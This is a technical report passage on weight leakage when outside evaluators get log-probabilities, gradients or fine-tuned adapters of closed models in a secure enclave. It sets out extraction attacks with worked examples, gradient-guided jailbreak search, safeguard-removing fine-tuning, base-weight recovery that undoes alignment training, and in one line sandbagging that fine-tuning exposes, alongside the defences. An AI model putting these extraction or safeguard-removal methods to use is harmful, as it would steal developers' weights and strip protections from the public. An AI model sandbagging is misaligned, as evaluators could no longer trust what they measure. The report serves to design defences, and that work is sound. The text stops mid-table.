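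By October 2025, most providers had withdrawn log-probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) named OpenAI as the only major company that still offered them, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. None of the published attacks works on an interface that returns only text and accepts no logit bias. An enclave that gave researchers access at levels AL2 and AL3 of the scale Charnock and colleagues propose would restore the log-probabilities that public interfaces have withdrawn.

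### Using the same pattern to identify a model

Customers can also use this pattern to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model, because each model's logits lie in their own subspace. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or some of the inner layers. If the subspace changes too, it has retrained the last layer. For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should keep the leak as a feature. They also doubted that a competitor could do much with a hidden dimension. They are probably right about that, but a developer that withholds its architecture even from embedded evaluators is unlikely to be persuaded.

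The subspace is easy to fake, because anyone who has extracted it can produce new logits that fit. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues describe a second pattern that is much harder to fake. Nearly all current language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer. In the toy model, the three hidden vectors all have length 5, so they lie on a circle. Multiplying by *W* stretches the circle into an ellipse, and a real model's logits lie on the equivalent of an ellipse in *h* dimensions. In tests on four open models, the model that produced the outputs always fitted them better than the other three did, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished between the last two saved versions of the same model.

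Five points determine an ellipse in a plane, but the number needed grows with the square of the hidden dimension. At *h* = 8,192, the attack needs about 33.6 million complete outputs, which would have cost about $16 million at OpenAI's September 2025 prices for GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years on the 64-processor machine the researchers used. They warn that this estimate is a rough extrapolation from much smaller ellipses, the largest of which had 256 dimensions. In a test on a model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64, the values they recovered closely matched the real ones.

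A trusted third party that holds the ellipse could therefore check that a set of exported log-probabilities came from the stated model, without the rest of the weights. The check needs the complete, unaltered set of log-probabilities for a token. Finlayson and colleagues note that altering the outputs erases the signature, so a developer that rounds or blurs them also makes this check impossible.

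### Extracting more from the model's choice of token

The attacks described so far recover only differences between logits. Adding the same constant, such as 10, to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic nobody can recover the logits' overall level from them. Computers round their results, however, and *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that an attacker can use this rounding to recover the level.

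The standard 32-bit floating-point format has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between the numbers it can represent double at each power of two. The gap is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above it. Two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as they would with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. Chen and Gong add a bias of 2 to the first token and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the second. In the original case, the first token's logit becomes 32 and the second's lands slightly above it, but the excess is less than half a gap, so the computer rounds it away. The tokens tie, and the first is chosen if the system breaks ties in its favour. In the shifted case, both sums stay below 32, where the gaps are smaller, so the excess survives the rounding and the second token is chosen. A single choice of token can therefore distinguish the two cases, even though their exact probabilities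 are identical.

Chen and Gong tested this on three widely used programs for running language models. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, they recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens for all 128 prompts on each program, using about 119 queries per prompt on average. They also extracted the complete last layer of a tiny model, TinyStories-260K, from token choices alone. The model has a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, so its last layer contains 32,768 weights. Extracting them took about 14,300 token choices for each of at least 96 prompts, or about 1.4 million in total.

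They ran these tests on servers they controlled, and the method needs the logits to stay exactly the same from one query to the next. When they changed the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together, the logits shifted slightly and 15 of 16 recovered pairs came out differently. A busy commercial service changes its batches all the time. The system can also stop the leak with little computation by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before it adds the bias. In their experiments, this removed all information about the logits' overall level and didn't change which tokens the model chose. It doesn't hide the differences between logits, so the older attacks would still work.

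Even this newest extension goes no further than the last layer, and no attack in this family has recovered the inner layers of a production language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do so, because the inner layers combine their inputs in non-linear ways and the simple algebra no longer applies. Gradients give an attacker more direct access to the inner layers, whereas token probabilities have so far revealed only the width of a model and well under 1% of the weights of a large one.

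### What it costs to withhold probabilities

The loss to the developer is small, so the defences must not hinder researchers much either. Evaluators use log-probabilities to check calibration, for example whether answers the model gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, and to score a model by the probability it assigns to a given text or answer. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities reduce the random variation in an evaluation's results, which is especially useful for rare behaviour. If a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply with a particular word, estimating that chance to within about 10% takes 100,000 sampled replies, while a single log-probability gives it directly.

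Withholding log-probabilities from a researcher spoils all of these measurements. If the researcher can still set a logit bias, the attack remains possible and needs about 15 times as many queries, going by Carlini and colleagues' figures, which is too little protection to justify the lost research. A developer would lose much less by letting researchers use log-probabilities inside the enclave and restricting which ones they export. Researchers could still export a calibration curve or an average score, which is only a few numbers, but readers couldn't recheck the result question by question.

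Removing the logit bias works better. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without the bias, though Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as the one that controls randomness, might leak the same information. Evaluators lose little if they still get log-probabilities. They can no longer force a model to choose between A, B, C and D, but Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would partly preserve that ability. This defence makes sense only for remote access, because a researcher with the raw logits can add a bias with ordinary arithmetic.

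A third option is to release log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, such as the top 20. If researchers can't apply a bias to bring other tokens into the list, the rank argument no longer reveals the hidden dimension. Each new prompt adds 20 known numbers but also a new hidden vector with *h* unknown ones, so the listed numbers would fit any hidden dimension above 20. Researchers can still measure calibration and run most multiple-choice tests, but measurements that depend on unlikely tokens become less reliable or impossible. A researcher can't calculate the probability the model assigns to a given text if some of its tokens are missing from the lists, and a dangerous answer whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1% may never appear.

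### Rounding and noise

Rounding seems an obvious compromise, but Carlini and colleagues tested it only on the weights. Storing Llama-7B's weights at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to the attack. The effect of rounding the outputs depends on how large the errors are compared with the smallest genuine singular values. If the developer rounds log-probabilities to steps of size *d*, the typical error is about 0.29*d*. In a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, errors of this size produce singular values of up to about

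0.29*d* × (√*m* + √*n*)

For 10,000 prompts and 10,000 tokens, rounding errors produce singular values of up to about 0.6 with two decimal places and about 6 with one. The attacker can't distinguish the model's own singular values below this level from the errors, but can still count those above it. Moderate rounding would therefore make the model look somewhat narrower than it is, as ordinary precision did with GPT-2 Small.

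Rounding log-probabilities to one decimal place does little harm to most honest measurements, because it changes each probability by at most about 5%. That hardly affects a calibration curve, and most of the errors cancel out over a text of a thousand tokens. But a researcher who compares a prompt with a slightly altered version can no longer see a difference of 0.02 in a log-probability. Rounding also doesn't protect the logits from a user who can set a bias. Attackers have recovered logits to 18 bits using only the name of the top token, which reveals less than any rounded probability.

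Noise can be larger than rounding errors, but its design matters more than its size. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tried several kinds:

- Fresh random noise on every query began to fail once the attacker repeated each prompt about 40 times and took the average.
- Adding the same fixed noise to every output fails because it leaves the number of independent directions essentially unchanged.
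- Multiplying the logits by random factors between 1 and 11 badly damaged the model's answers and still left the hidden dimension visible.
- Sorting the noise into the same order as the logits, so that the most likely token stays on top, gave the secret away by itself. The hidden dimension of the open model Mistral-7B showed up in the sorted noise even without the logits.

Boyle and colleagues propose computing the noise from the model's last hidden vector and a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't average it out by repeating the prompt, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Because more sophisticated averaging might still defeat simple additive noise, they first apply a nonlinear function to the logits that preserves their order. They report that this resisted every attack they tried and kept the model's text quality high.

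Noise that leaves the model's text good can still spoil measurements. An honest evaluator can't average it away by repeating a prompt, and it hides small effects in single prompts. Altering the logits also changes the probabilities systematically, so a calibration test would describe the altered outputs rather than the model. The noise is better suited to a public service than to an enclave, unless researchers measure the exact values and the developer adds noise only to the item-by-item data they export.

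Carlini and colleagues suggest a less disruptive defence, which is to add false dimensions to the last layer and fill them with small random numbers. In their test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. The change barely affects the model's predictions, so most measurements would still be usable. It misleads outsiders who analyse published data, but not a researcher who can inspect the architecture directly.

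### Limiting the numbers per prompt

A general limit on queries helps protect model structure only if each query reveals little. Finding a hidden dimension of 8,192 takes about 17 million queries when each returns four logits, far more than any normal evaluation needs. If each query returns all the logits, 8,193 prompts are enough, and many ordinary evaluations use that many.

The size of the export is a better obstacle in that case. The attacker needs at least 8,193 logits for each of 8,193 prompts. At 16 bits per logit, that is 134 MB, more than five times the strict project budget of 25 MB from the previous section. The last layer would take up 1.6 GB in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But six projects could pool their exports to find the hidden dimension, and the data for a model with a hidden dimension below about 3,500 would fit into a single budget. The budget also doesn't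 stop a researcher from doing the calculation inside the enclave and exporting only the answer.

Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many biased queries a user could make about any one prompt, since the attack needs at least *h* logits for each. They saw serious problems with this for a public service. The provider would have to remember every user's queries, people could get around the limit with several accounts, and a limit based on the real hidden dimension would reveal it. An enclave has few users, all of them known, and can log everything they export. The developer could therefore allow, say, 100 log-probabilities per prompt, counted across all teams, and use the same limit for every model so that it doesn't reveal the hidden dimension. Scoring a text takes only one log-probability per prompt, because each token has its own preceding text, and a multiple-choice question takes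 four or five. Only studies of the whole probability distribution would exceed the limit, and researchers can run those inside the enclave and export a summary.

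## Gradients as a route to the weights

A gradient can be an exact copy of some of the weights. In the toy model with five tokens, the logit of token D is *g*₁ − *g*₂, so its gradient with respect to the hidden vector is (1, −1), which is D's row of the last layer. In a model with a hidden dimension of 8,192, one such gradient contains 8,192 weights. Most gradients mix the weights with other quantities, and how much they reveal about the weights depends on where in the model the researcher takes them.

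Evaluators use gradients mainly as a tool. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists two uses: finding phrases that trigger a hidden backdoor, and identifying which parts of an input most influenced a decision. Gradients with respect to the input also guide the search for adversarial prompts, which are texts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers use gradients with respect to the weights to train models and, in influence studies, to estimate which training examples shaped an answer.

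### What each gradient contains

Take a single layer *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is the vector of incoming activations. Let *δ* be the gradient with respect to *y*, which the computer has already worked out from the layers above. Then

input gradient = *W*ᵀ*δ*

weight gradient = *δx*ᵀ

The input gradient is a sum of the rows of *W*, each multiplied by one entry of *δ*. The weight gradient is an outer product, a table in which each entry is the product of one entry of *δ* and one entry of *x*. Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), *x* is (2, 5) and *δ* is (1, 0). The input gradient is then (1, 2), the first row of *W*. The weight gradient has the rows (2, 5) and (0, 0), so it contains *x* but nothing from *W*.

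Someone who knows *δ* can therefore solve for *W* after collecting as many independent input gradients as *W* has rows. Without *δ*, the gradients still show which directions the rows span, much as logits do for the last layer.

A weight gradient exposes the training data more readily than the weights. For a single example, every row of a layer's weight gradient is a multiple of the layer's input, so the first layer's gradient can reveal a confidential training example. In a simple chain of layers, the weight gradients of two neighbouring layers reveal the earlier layer's input and output, up to scale, and enough such pairs determine that layer's weights. Training adds up many weight gradients, and an adapter stores the accumulated result in compact form.

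The large size of a weight gradient does less to prevent its export than it seems to. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the gradient has 67 million entries, or 134 MB at 16 bits each. But the gradient for a single token can be computed from *x* and *δ*, which together take up only 33 kB.

### Rebuilding a small network from its gradients

A service that explains its decisions might return only the gradient with respect to the input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that this is enough to rebuild a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, if the attacker can also see ordinary outputs. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network computes

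*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *wᵢ* max(*Aᵢ* · *x*, 0)

where *Aᵢ* holds the weights going into unit *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight coming out of it. An active unit adds *wᵢAᵢ* to the input gradient, and an inactive one adds nothing.

Take two units with *A*₁ = (0.6, 0.8), *w*₁ = 5, *A*₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and *w*₂ = −5. The network is then

*f*(*x*) = max(3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, 0) − max(4*x*₁ − 3*x*₂, 0)

The attacker keeps *x*₂ at 1, increases *x*₁ and asks for gradients along the way.

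| Value of *x*₁ | Active units | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.33 | None | (0, 0) |
| −1.33 to 0.75 | First | (3, 4) |
| Above 0.75 | Both | (−1, 7) |

The gradient changes by (3, 4), which is *w*₁*A*₁, at the first boundary and by (−4, 3), which is *w*₂*A*₂, at the second. To find a boundary, the attacker takes two points with different gradients, tests the midpoint and keeps a half in which the gradient changes. The attacker repeats this until the two points are so close that probably only one boundary lies between them.

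The attacker can't tell from the change in the gradient which side of the boundary a unit is active on. If the second unit were active on the other side, with the same outgoing weight, the gradient would still change by (−4, 3). The attacker can tell the two cases apart from ordinary outputs. At the point (2, 1), the real network outputs 5, while the network with the second unit reversed would output 10. The attacker never learns *Aᵢ* and *wᵢ* separately, but doesn't need to, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every output unchanged.

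The method needs on the order of *h* log *h* queries for a network with *h* hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of *dh* queries, where *d* is the number of inputs. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, *h* log *h* is about 460 and *dh* is 78,400, before constant factors. The proof assumes that the gradients are exact and that the vectors *Aᵢ* are linearly independent. The second assumption rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

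Milli and colleagues also tried a rougher method on larger networks, training a copy to match the gradients as well as the outputs. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For two deeper image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. These tests measured how well the copies classified images, so they show that gradients speed up imitation, which is a weaker result than recovering the weights.

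The saving also depends on whether one counts queries or the numbers they return. The gradient for one of the digit images has 784 entries, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers. A thousand ordinary answers contain 10,000 numbers if each gives ten class probabilities. A query budget that counts a gradient as one query would therefore badly underestimate how much it reveals, but a cap on exported data would largely correct for this.

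### Estimating the same quantities from outputs

Withholding gradients doesn't fully solve the problem, because anyone can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the output changes. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built an attack on this idea and compared it to breaking a cipher. The attacker first finds an input at which one unit is exactly on its boundary, then takes a small step *ε* in both directions along a vector *Δ* and calculates

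[*f*(*x* + *εΔ*) + *f*(*x* − *εΔ*) − 2*f*(*x*)] / *ε*

If no unit switches on or off, this is zero, because the network is linear there. On a unit's boundary it equals *wᵢ*|*Aᵢ* · *Δ*|. In the two-unit network, the point (−4, 3) is on the first unit's boundary and the output there is 0. With *ε* = 0.01, stepping forward and back along *x*₁ gives outputs of 0.03 and 0, so the formula gives 3. For steps along *x*₂, the formula gives 4. For steps along both at once, it gives 7, so the two entries have the same sign, since opposite signs would give 1. The attacker has recovered (3, 4) without seeing a gradient. In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs and then treats the second layer as the first.

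The 2020 attack extracted a network of 100,480 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, with a maximum error of about one billionth. Its running time could grow exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) avoided this exponential growth and extracted a network of 1.2 million weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) showed that the predicted label alone can be enough to extract the weights.

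All of these attacks required the attacker to know the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this requirement by guessing the width of each layer, starting from one unit. If the guess is three units too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. Extracting the largest network they list took 8 to 14 million queries and, depending on the method, 44 minutes to 2.5 hours. Hiding the architecture does little to protect the weights of a network this size.

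| Attack | What the attacker sees | Largest network listed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Exact output | 100,480 weights, one hidden layer |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction*, 2023 | Exact output | 1.2 million weights, eight hidden layers |
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction*, 2024 | Label only | About 100,000 weights |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Exact output, architecture unknown | About 55,000 weights, two hidden layers |

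The 2020 attack relied on 64-bit arithmetic because it subtracts numbers that are almost equal. If the two-unit network's outputs were near 100, the two common 16-bit formats could represent them only in steps of about 0.06 or 0.5, and rounding would hide the differences of 0.03 and 0.04. A larger change to the input would make the differences larger, but in a big network it would soon cross other units' boundaries. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) cites this need for precision, and the small, simple networks tested so far, as reasons such attacks don't apply to its own larger 16-bit models.

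Low precision gives less protection if the attacker has real gradients. In the two-unit network, the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (3, 4) at the first boundary, and 16-bit rounding hardly affects a jump of that size. The rounding that protects a developer's public interface may therefore not protect exported gradients.

### How far this carries to language models

A model with a trillion weights is about 800,000 times larger than the largest network in the table. Language models also commonly use smooth functions such as GELU in place of ReLU, so their units have no sharp boundaries. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov called ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack and expected any function without straight pieces to stop it. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended such attacks to smooth functions in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear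 Activations* and concluded that smoothness is not an effective protection. Further research could overcome the other obstacles too.

Users of a public model have to enter tokens, so they can't move an input gradually along a line. A researcher with white-box access can bypass the tokens and feed any vector into any part of the model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) presents an attack for this setting. It targets the feed-forward block, a standard part of the transformers behind current language models, and compares the block's outputs for an input vector and its negative. The attack is more complicated in a complete transformer because normalisation rescales the whole vector, so changing one entry changes all the others, and because attention combines information from different tokens.

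Depth makes extraction harder even in much simpler networks, because errors in one layer carry over into the next. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tested extraction with privileged access to gradients, hidden activations and even the target's parameters. On their largest synthetic network, they recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer when the network used ReLU. With a ReLU variant that lets a fraction of each negative number through, they recovered 51 to 57 units.

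The theorem by Milli and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer, and they left open whether it extends to two. The experiments on complete networks go up to about a million weights. It is only a conjecture that someone could rebuild a whole transformer from gradients with respect to its input.

The algebra of *y* = *Wx* holds at any size for gradients taken between inner layers, so the main protection is the cap on exported data. The strict project budget of 25 MB allows 12.5 million 16-bit numbers, enough for at most about 0.001% of the weights in a trillion-weight model at that precision. Gradients can reveal close to that many weights because nearly every number in them can help determine one.

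The published attacks are mostly useful for judging what outsiders could do with an honest team's exports, because a malicious researcher whose program can read the weights doesn't need cryptanalysis to recover them. An honest team's data would be poorly suited to these attacks, since the team computes its gradients on ordinary prompts, which rarely fall just on either side of a single unit's boundary.

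### What to export instead of gradients

Most evaluations need gradients only as an intermediate step, so the team can use them inside the enclave and export something smaller. The table assumes a prompt of 100 tokens, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and 16 bits per number. The entries on weights are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Export | Size | Help in rebuilding weights | What else it can reveal |
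|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input gradient | 1.6 MB | Unproven for a whole transformer, high between inner layers | Hidden dimension |
| Clipped or noised gradient | Up to 1.6 MB | Less, by an unknown amount | Hidden dimension |
| Scores for the ten most influential tokens | About 30 bytes | Very little | Some help with imitation |
| Length (norm) of the gradient | 2 bytes | Almost none | Whether the text was in the training data |
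| Adversarial prompt of 20 tokens | About 40 bytes | Almost none | A way past the safeguards |

Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length but leaves its direction unchanged, and the direction is most of what an attacker needs. The evidence on noise is mixed. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model. In one study, combining clipping, masking and noise reduced leaks about which examples were in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, with little damage to the explanations, but it reported no results for model extraction. In another, deliberately distorting the explanations changed the accuracy of extracted models by at most 0.65 percentage points. Milli and colleagues also found that averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of an input, a common way to make explanations clearer, gave practically no protection.

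An enclave can release only one noised version of each gradient so that an attacker can't average out the noise. Differential privacy adds noise with a mathematical guarantee, but if the developer applies it during training, the guarantee covers individual training records rather than the weights, and Oksuz and colleagues point out that someone can still copy the model. Noised gradients are a poor compromise for language models because they make the research less precise and nobody has shown how much noise would protect the weights.

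Token scores are usually closer to what readers want. To calculate them, the team multiplies the gradient at each token by the vector that represents the token, which gives one number per token, and keeps the ten largest. Readers therefore can't check whether the omitted tokens mattered. Even these scores may help someone copy the model. In a study of image models, training copies on explanations as well as predictions raised their accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But those explanations covered whole images, and Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on text.

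A gradient norm is smaller still, but it can be more sensitive than the token scores. The survey cites experiments in which the size or spread of a gradient helped distinguish training examples from other data. A table of norms for a thousand books could therefore help someone infer which ones the developer trained on, though it would be useless for rebuilding the model. The team can reduce this risk by exporting only averages over large groups of texts.

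To find an adversarial prompt, a program uses the gradient to estimate which token changes would most increase the probability of a forbidden answer. It tests the best candidates, keeps the most effective one and repeats. The final prompt reveals almost nothing about the weights, and anyone with access to the same model can check whether it works. But a working prompt is also a jailbreak, so the team may have to give it to the developer and publish only its success rate until the developer has fixed the weakness.

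## Fine-tuned adapters and merged checkpoints

Evaluators fine-tune a closed model to find out what it could do with a little more training. Fine-tuning can also bring back skills hidden by sandbagging, as it did in the contest run by Taylor and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues argue that it gives a more reliable upper limit on a model's capabilities because it draws out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss.

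Fine-tuning also shows how easily someone could train away a model's safeguards. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained small adapters for six open models on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Evaluators who do the same to a closed model have good reasons to keep the adapter, because they can run new tests with it and another team can use it to check their claims.

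### How LoRA stores a change

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, which are the only numbers that training changes:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can have. For example, if *B* is the column (1, 2) and *A* is the row (3, 1), their product has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The second row is twice the first, so the product has rank 1.

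If *W* is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and the adapter has rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers. *W* contains 67.1 million, so the adapter is 0.4% of its size. In a model with 80 layers, adapting two such matrices per layer takes 42 million numbers, or 84 MB at 16 bits each. That is over three times the strict project budget of 25 MB. A rank 4 adapter would be 21 MB, which is within the budget.

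### One merged checkpoint

*BA* has the same shape as *W*, so a researcher can add the two and save only the sum. This merged checkpoint runs without a separate adapter, but it is also a nearly exact copy of the developer's weights. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) found that the original weights in a fine-tuned image model were typically two to three orders of magnitude larger than the change from fine-tuning. A merged matrix in that model would therefore differ from the original by roughly 0.1% to 1%.

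An export cap stops a whole merged checkpoint, which is as big as the model. File size also helps reviewers notice when a researcher has saved the merged version by mistake, because a merged matrix takes up 134 MB and its rank-16 adapter only 0.5 MB. Reviewers should still look at exports in combination, because anyone who has both a merged matrix and its adapter can subtract the adapter's update from the merged matrix and get *W* exactly.

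If a merged checkpoint leaks, the developer can probably recognise it, which helps to prove the theft afterwards. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compared models by the singular values of their weight matrices. Fine-tuned versions of the open model Llama-2-7B scored above 0.96 for similarity to the original, while unrelated models scored close to zero.

### Recovering the base from several merged checkpoints

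An attacker who has several merged checkpoints from the same base can work out the base without seeing any of the adapters. Suppose three copies of a 3 × 3 matrix each differ from the original in a different cell, which is a change of rank 1. If the first copy has a 7 in the top left corner and the other two have a 5, the original value was 5. The attacker can correct the other two altered cells in the same way. With only two copies, the attacker couldn't tell which one had changed in a given cell.

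Real adapters change almost every cell, so the attacker has to compare directions instead. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, state this as an optimisation problem. Given *n* merged matrices *W*′ᵢ, find one shared matrix *W* and *n* separate changes *Mᵢ* that minimise

Σᵢ ‖*W*′ᵢ − (*W* + *Mᵢ*)‖², where each *Mᵢ* has rank at most *r*

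Their method, Spectral DeTuning, starts with the average of all the copies as its estimate of *W*. It subtracts this estimate from each copy and keeps the *r* strongest directions of what remains as that copy's change. It then subtracts each change from its copy, averages the results to get a better estimate of *W*, and repeats both steps several hundred times. The method works better if it starts with a rank of 1 and raises it whenever progress stalls.

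The table gives typical errors per weight, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors. The two Mistral rows cover training on example conversations and training on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Base model | Rank | Merged copies | Error if the attacker uses one copy as it is | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 16 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 32 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
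| Mistral-7B, conversations | 64 | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, answer pairs | 64 | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. For Mistral-7B, recovery undid the training that had aligned the model with human preferences. The attack needs no training data and never runs the model. A cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards can finish it in under five minutes for Mistral-7B. The attacker can work out the rank from the difference between two copies. Layers that nobody fine-tuned are identical in every copy, so they need no recovery.

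Higher ranks make it harder to recover the base model. With five copies of the image classifier, the attack worked well at rank 8, but in one test at rank 32 the result was hardly better than an unmodified copy. The Mistral copies were trained on overlapping samples of the same data, which may have made their changes harder to separate. Teams in an enclave would train on more varied data, so an attacker might need fewer copies. Horwitz and colleagues left open whether anyone could recover a base model from fully fine-tuned copies.

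The attack recovers the model the adapters started from. If the developer finished its safety training before loading the model into the enclave, the attacker gets the safety-trained model and no earlier version. That is a modest gain for a thief who already has several complete merged copies. The attack is more dangerous to a developer that publishes several LoRA versions of a base model it expects to keep secret.

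Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) have since proposed one for models that run on customers' phones. They move the four strongest components of each weight matrix into the authorised adapters, so the base model produces garbage without those adapters. This kept Spectral DeTuning from recovering Stable Diffusion 1.5, though they claim only practical resistance, not a cryptographic guarantee. An enclave can defend against the attack more simply by not letting any merged weights out.

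### What the bare factors reveal

An adapter exported without the base model contains only the weights in *B* and *A*. Their shapes give the dimensions of each adapted matrix. The file usually also names the layer each pair belongs to, because anyone loading the adapter needs that information. If the team adapted every layer, the file also reveals how many layers the model has.

Spectral DeTuning doesn't work on bare factors, because *W* isn't part of the product *BA*. Training leaves faint traces of the base in an adapter, since the gradients that shape *B* and *A* depend on the model's other weights. No published attack appears to have turned those traces into base weights. A single rank-16 adapter could not reveal much, since 262,144 numbers can't determine 67.1 million independent ones. Hundreds of adapters trained on the same base would contain enough numbers, but it is an open question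 whether the weights could be recovered from them.

Some adapters do contain part of *W*. The training method PiSSA initializes *B* and *A* with the strongest components of *W*, and an adapter that has had little training will still hold most of them. Ahn and colleagues deliberately put such components in their adapters, and found that Llama 3 could no longer predict text without them. A team that uses PiSSA should subtract the starting product of *B* and *A* from the final one, then factor the result into a new *B* and *A* for export.

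The factors also carry information about the training data. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a program to read adapters without running the base model. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking 100%, it scored 90% at identifying which facial features were in an image adapter's training data, but only 61% at identifying which emotions were in a text adapter's. Its predictions of adapters' scores on a science test had a correlation of 0.99 with their real scores. The program learned from labelled adapters for the same base model, which outsiders would not have for a closed model.

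This leak mostly threatens the researchers, whose private test questions may be in the training data. They also face a risk from a dishonest developer. *MineGrad* (2026) describes how someone who tampers with the base model and the adapter's modules before training can recover sensitive examples from the fine-tuning data.

### When the base is public and the change is secret

A company may build a private text classifier, such as a safety filter, by adding a secret last layer to a public encoder. The encoder turns each text into a vector, and the secret layer turns that vector into a score for each class. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on such classifiers. The attacker computes the vectors with the public encoder, gets the class probabilities from the service and uses both to solve for the secret layer.

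For a classifier with two classes and vectors of two numbers, the difference between the two scores is *a*₁*y*₁ + *a*₂*y*₂ + *b*. The attacker gets this difference by subtracting one log-probability from the other. If the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give differences of 3, 1 and 6, then *a*₁ is 5, *a*₂ is 3 and *b* is −2. For vectors of *n* numbers, the attacker needs *n* + 1 texts. These can be ordinary, so the queries look like normal use.

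When the company had left the encoder unchanged, between 513 and 1,536 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on every test input. But these targets were poor classifiers. Those that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative were right 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 87% to 91% when the company had also fine-tuned the encoder. Fine-tuning also reduced the copy's agreement with the target to about 80% on that task and to 44% on a harder three-class task, where guessing would give about 33%. Agreement fell because the public encoder then gave only approximate vectors.

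Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues got better results by first training a copy of the encoder on the service's answers and then solving for the last layer. With the larger of two query budgets, this usually beat training alone, by up to 4 percentage points of agreement. Charnock and colleagues cite the paper for the risk that white-box access could expose a model's weights, but it is weak evidence for that because the exact recovery covers one layer on top of an encoder the attacker already has.

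Newer results are mixed on whether a public base helps an attacker copy an adapted model. *StolenLoRA* (2025) presents a way to copy an adapted image model's behavior by starting from the public base and training on synthetic images. But in *Gecko* (2026), attackers with 6,400 queries trained copies of an image classifier that had a public encoder and a private last layer. Copies that reused the exact encoder reached 56% accuracy, while those free to retrain everything reached 86%.

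Scrambling the fine-tuned weights with a secret transformation gives little protection. Fine-tuning changes the public weights only slightly, so an attacker can look for the transformation that makes the scrambled matrix match the public one. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* reports that this recovers the fine-tuned weights without any knowledge of the defence.

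If a closed model's base weights leak, or the developer releases them years later, every adapter exported from the enclave becomes usable, including any that a team trained to remove the safeguards.

### Continuing the work without exporting the adapter

Honest readers gain little from an exported adapter because they can't run it without the base model. The work can continue in three ways that don't require exporting the adapter.

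| What leaves | Size | What other researchers can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
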